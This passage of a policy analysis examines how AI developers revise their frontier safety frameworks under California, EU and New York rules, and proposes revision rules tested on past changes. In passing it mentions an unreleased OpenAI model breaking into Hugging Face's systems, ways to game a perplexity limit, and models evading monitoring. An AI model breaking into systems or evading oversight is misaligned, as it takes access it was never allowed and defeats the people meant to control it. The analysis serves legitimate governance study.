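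A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a false statement the law prohibits can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Because $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue, the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

The attorney general must learn of a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

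### The European code

The European Union's rules on revision, set out in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), are more detailed. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is optional, and they may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

A company that signs the code must assess its framework every 12 months, starting when it puts a model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that it is not following it. The code gives examples of such grounds:

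- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
- A model's abilities have changed materially, or its safeguards have become less effective.

The incident or near miss can involve another company's model, if that model is similar to the signatory's own. After OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, every signatory with a comparable model would have had reason to check whether its own framework was still adequate.

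In the assessment, the company first considers whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It then lists every case in which it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent further failures. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in 2024, when it published its four shortfalls. The code requires companies to do this every year.

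The code would also have made it harder to leave a standard blank, as OpenAI did for Critical cyber capabilities. Signatories must at least outline the safeguards they would need at each level of risk, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached.

A signatory must write a changelog for every update, so nobody has to decide whether a change is material. The changelog must explain "how and why" the framework changed and give a version number and a date. The signatory must also give the unredacted text of each update to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, within five business days of approving it.

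A signatory to the code has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The code doesn't require the summary to include the changelog, so European officials may know why a company loosened a rule when outside researchers don't.

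The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

### New York's version

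New York's RAISE Act will largely repeat California's rules on revision when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline, and it also leaves "material modification" undefined. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including updates, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it.

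The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's attorney general can sue, but the act gives private citizens no right to do so.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department might therefore be able to decide what counts as material, which would probably influence how companies read the same words in California.

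| | California | European code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Yearly | Every 12 months | Yearly |
| Events that force an earlier review | Developer sets its own | Incidents, near misses, and changes in models or safeguards | Developer sets its own |
| Explanation required | For material changes | For every update | For material changes |
| Who receives the new text | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days | The public, within 30 days |
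| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |

### Why two companies keep a second document

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI published its own document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices align with the California law and the European code.

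Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance document because it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures against the worst risks, not cover every legal obligation. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. California law calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic uses the word for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate because it includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

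These explanations are reasonable, but the companies don't mention another incentive. A company can be fined for breaking its own legal framework, so it has a reason to include only the promises it is most sure it can keep and put the more ambitious ones elsewhere.

Having two documents also makes it harder to tell which risks a company covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal document covers "harmful manipulation", a closely related risk. Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations or nuclear weapons, but California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with nuclear weapons, so Anthropic's compliance framework has to address both. A reader who compared only successive versions of the voluntary policies would overestimate how many risks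 the companies have dropped.

### What legal force the voluntary policy keeps

Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months in its voluntary policy, but only "regularly" in its legal framework, and then goes five months without testing. If only the legal framework counts under SB 53, the developer has probably broken no law. It could also delete the three-month promise without publishing a justification, because the deletion would not modify its legal framework.

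Whistleblowers could lose some protection too. SB 53 protects safety employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports the missed tests might be reporting neither. Anthropic has its own process for reporting breaches of its policy and promises to protect those who use it, but Anthropic can amend that promise.

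The voluntary policy still has some legal force. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented technical and organizational protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies fit that description, so the attorney general could argue that they count as frameworks too. OpenAI's statement that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach might help that argument. The companies would answer that they wrote separate documents to show which promises they meant to be legally binding.

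The ban on false statements is a firmer basis for enforcement. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that it was maintaining certain protections when it had switched them off, it could be fined. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would rarely catch a company that sincerely promised future safeguards and later weakened them.

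Keeping ambitious promises legally unenforceable has some benefit. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove the most demanding ones, and the public would lose a standard to hold the company to. But companies could keep this benefit and still mark which commitments in the voluntary policy also appear in the legal one, so readers would know which promises the companies could drop without owing the public an explanation.

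Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have written a separate legal document. The GovAI analysis tentatively welcomes this because it considers a separate document unnecessary. If the Frontier Safety Framework is Google's framework under California law, every material change to it needs a published justification. In its April note, Google DeepMind justified the new lower thresholds as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner", but gave no reason for narrowing its promise to reassess updated models. If that change was material, Google would have needed to justify it elsewhere by May 17.

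## Which revision rules would have worked on past changes

Publishing an amendment lets outsiders see that a developer has weakened a commitment, but usually only after the new text has taken effect. Researchers have proposed further rules for revising frameworks, and others come from medicine. The easiest way to judge these rules is to test them on changes developers have already made.

### What researchers have proposed

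Most proposals are about how developers should describe their changes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments within six months. They point out that a company might do this because it had learned something, wanted a simpler public document, or intended to do less. They suggest changelogs that give the reasons for changes, to help outsiders tell which explanation applies.

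*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere.

Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. These explanations left out 30 percent of the material changes and described another 34 percent too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed. For example, Microsoft used the phrase "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog when it went from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to discussing them at least every twelve.

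Companies did not clearly disclose 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This gap is somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the classification, using rules that Zhu wrote. The gap also almost disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure, so companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings less clearly.

Zhu counts 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, including 27 that the company's explanation didn't mention even in general terms. One of those 27 ended Anthropic's promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Under a duty to list every change, Anthropic would have had to tell readers about this one, but it could still have made the change.

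Williams and Freund suggest promises about process, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. They also warn the industry against settling on one approach too early, because they don't expect current frameworks to remain adequate. Any rule for revision therefore has to leave room for changes in approach.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI has proposed limits that developers would expect to raise over time. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that developers agree on common limits for their models and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30.

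In most frameworks, a developer loosens a rule and explains the change at the same time or later. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree beforehand on what they had to demonstrate before raising a limit. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a "way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh for a first draft, but without a number nobody could show that a company had exceeded the limit.

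OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

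Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes them:

- Loss covers only pretraining and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
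- A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model less capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals.

The first objection is the best documented. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites an even larger gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, so the two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests.

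To illustrate the second objection, suppose a company trains a model to give one word in every hundred a millionth of its proper probability. This adds 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to the loss and raises perplexity by about 15 percent. The model can still do nearly everything it could before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

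Larsen and colleagues also warn that raising a limit could undo much of the slowdown, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If algorithms became three times as effective in a year, companies could apply the whole gain as soon as the limit rose. This is a good argument for raising limits in small steps. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would buy time and companies could improve the standard later.

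Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the real dangers but harder to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied widely with its assumptions, so developers who set a limit at twice the normal rate could spend months arguing about whether anyone had crossed it.

### Six candidate rules

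The table lists six rules that a developer could adopt without waiting for an agreement with its competitors. The 60-day period is only an example.

| Rule | What the developer would have to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One provision at a time | Decide on each commitment separately, unless it depends on another | Akl and colleagues' "unit of update" |
| Triggers fixed in advance | List the events that oblige it to review a commitment | The Australian consortium and the European code |
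| Higher proof for loosening | Produce good evidence that a protection is unnecessary before removing it | The WHO panel's approach to antibody drugs |
| Delay before loosening | Publish a loosening 60 days before relying on it | NHMRC's public consultations |
| No redrawing during testing | Judge each model by the text in force when its tests began | Protocols that reviewers write before seeing results |
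| Independent reasons | Publish an outside assessment together with each loosening | Stelling and colleagues on reasons, and the WHO's separation of reviewers from the panel |

Three of these rules apply only to loosening, so someone has to decide which changes count as loosening. A developer's own description is not enough. Anthropic called its revision of April 2, 2026 "mostly clarificatory", but Zhu found that it weakened four commitments and added one. Many changes also strengthen one aspect of a commitment and weaken another, as did 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced.

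A developer could avoid most of this argument by following both texts during the 60 days and applying the stricter one wherever they differ. Suppose it learns that its virology exam misses models that are good at coaching novices in the laboratory. It could add a coaching test the same day, but it would have to keep using the old exam for 60 days.

### The rules applied to four changes

| Rule | Insider exclusion (May 2025) | Removal of persuasion (April 2025) | Anthropic's redesign (February 2026) | Research threshold (July 2026) |
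|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provision at a time | Left alone | Left alone, after a separate decision | Split into separate decisions | Left alone |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Left alone | Left alone, but reviewed in 2026 | Left alone | Left alone |
| Higher proof for loosening | Blocked | Blocked | Central change blocked | Blocked until Anthropic compared both wordings |
| Delay before loosening | Delayed to July 13 | Delayed to June 14 | Delayed to April 25 | Delayed to September 6 |
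| No redrawing during testing | Left alone | Delayed for models in testing | Delayed for models in testing | Delayed for models in testing |
| Independent reasons | Delayed for the assessment | Delayed for the assessment | Delayed for the assessment | Delayed for the assessment |
| Harm from a wrong block | Effort diverted from a larger danger | Unneeded tests, or a useful model held back | A careful company stops while others continue | A false alarm |

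The first two rules are the most characteristic of living guidelines, but they would not have blocked any of the four changes. A developer can follow both while weakening one provision after another.

The delay would have mattered most for the insider exclusion. The old security standard would have applied for at least the first 43 days after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Unless its security already protected against the excluded insiders, Anthropic would have had to improve it or postpone the release of Claude Opus 4.

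The rule against redrawing thresholds would not have applied to this change, because Anthropic altered a safeguard and left the threshold unchanged. The rule should also cover the safeguards a model will need. The higher standard of proof would have blocked the change until Anthropic estimated how likely insider theft was. That could have done harm if Anthropic was right that jailbreaks were the larger danger, because security staff would have spent months on insider theft instead.

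**Persuasion.** OpenAI did not publish evidence in 2025 that persuasion was harmless enough to stop testing for, so the higher standard would have kept the category. A few more tests would have taken little effort. Keeping all the old restrictions could have had a bigger downside, since OpenAI might have held back a useful model for being good at arguing. The effects of that ability on opinion later turned out to fade within months.

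OpenAI could have avoided this choice by deciding on the tests and the restrictions separately. It could then have relaxed the restrictions and kept the tests. A trigger tied to large randomized experiments would also have required it to reconsider when the persuasion studies appeared in 2026.

Delaying Anthropic's redesign until April 25 would have caused the company little difficulty, because by its account the situation that would force it to pause had not yet arisen. Critics would have had two months to respond before the promise to pause lapsed. Anthropic might also have had to judge Claude Mythos Preview against the old entry-level research threshold that spring.

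Splitting the rewrite into separate decisions would have been useful but difficult. The new industry recommendations replaced the old higher safety levels, so Anthropic had to decide on both together. But its argument about competitors had nothing to do with removing nuclear weapons from the framework or deleting references to cyber operations, so Anthropic should have decided on those removals separately and given its reasons for them.

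The higher standard of proof works worst here. Anthropic withdrew its promise because it thought the world could become less safe if it paused alone. It did not argue that the danger had fallen. If it was right, keeping the promise was also risky, so there was less reason to require much stronger evidence for dropping it. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. Under the old promise, it might have had to pause then, for much longer than six weeks. Whether that would have been good depends mostly on what its competitors would have done.

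**The research threshold.** The rule against redrawing would have required Anthropic to judge models already in testing by the April wording. Anthropic might have reached the same verdict, since its estimate of observed progress was just below two, but the timing of the revision would have looked much less suspicious.

A ban on changing thresholds during testing would be unworkable, because large developers are nearly always testing something. Judging each model by the version of the framework in force when its tests began avoids this problem, but it keeps ambiguous rules in use for longer. Anthropic could have addressed the ambiguity by reporting its conclusion under each reading. If the stricter reading had produced a false alarm, the main result would probably have been more outside review.

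These four changes were all controversial, so testing only against them makes rules that slow developers down look better. Anthropic's removal of the sixfold safety buffer in 2024 is a counterexample. The company could prove that nobody could measure the buffer, but not that it was unnecessary. A strict standard of proof would have kept a meaningless requirement in force indefinitely, while the delay would have kept it for 60 days. When nobody can carry out a commitment, the developer should only have to prove that it is unworkable and offer the nearest workable replacement.

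### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The most serious difference is that AI developers write rules for themselves. A developer could adopt all six rules and later repeal them by the same procedure it uses for any other amendment. Requiring an outside body's consent to loosen the revision rules could fix this, and so could a law. Amodei has proposed legislation that combines audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but companies would still need a separate rule about who approves amendments.

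Most of the evidence is also private. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. The average was 53 percent overall but only 17 percent for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The scores depended on what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security could still score zero if it had not disclosed its practices. Giving reviewers confidential access only partly solves this problem, because the public then has to trust the reviewers' judgment.

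Old texts are easier to share than security details, but companies don't always keep them available. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its legal compliance framework from the site that hosts it. The changelog is still there, but readers can't check it against the texts it describes. Anthropic could fix this by restoring the files.

Medicine usually has more and larger trials to work with. The laboratory trial of AI help would have needed about 640 people, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in novices' success rate. Developers could jointly pay for a trial of that size. Until they do, a rule that accepts only trials as proof would make loosening a framework almost impossible. Developers should therefore state beforehand what combination of weaker evidence would be enough, and state honestly how certain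 that evidence is.

Newer models might also appear before such a trial finished, as they did before METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report came out. Faster reviewers would help, but the rule can also allow for the delay. A finding that a protection is unnecessary should expire when a significantly more capable model arrives, unless someone shows that the finding still holds. The protection would then return by default, which would give the developer a reason to keep its evidence up to date.

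Viruses and attackers both adapt, but attackers can also read a developer's changelog and look for the weakest safeguard. Developers can publish the change and the general reason for it while sharing technical details only with confidential reviewers. During the 60 days, they should also have skilled testers, who know exactly what the developer plans to remove, try to defeat the remaining safeguards. Even if those testers fail, others might still succeed, so the developer needs to be able to restore the old protection within hours, without waiting for another amendment.
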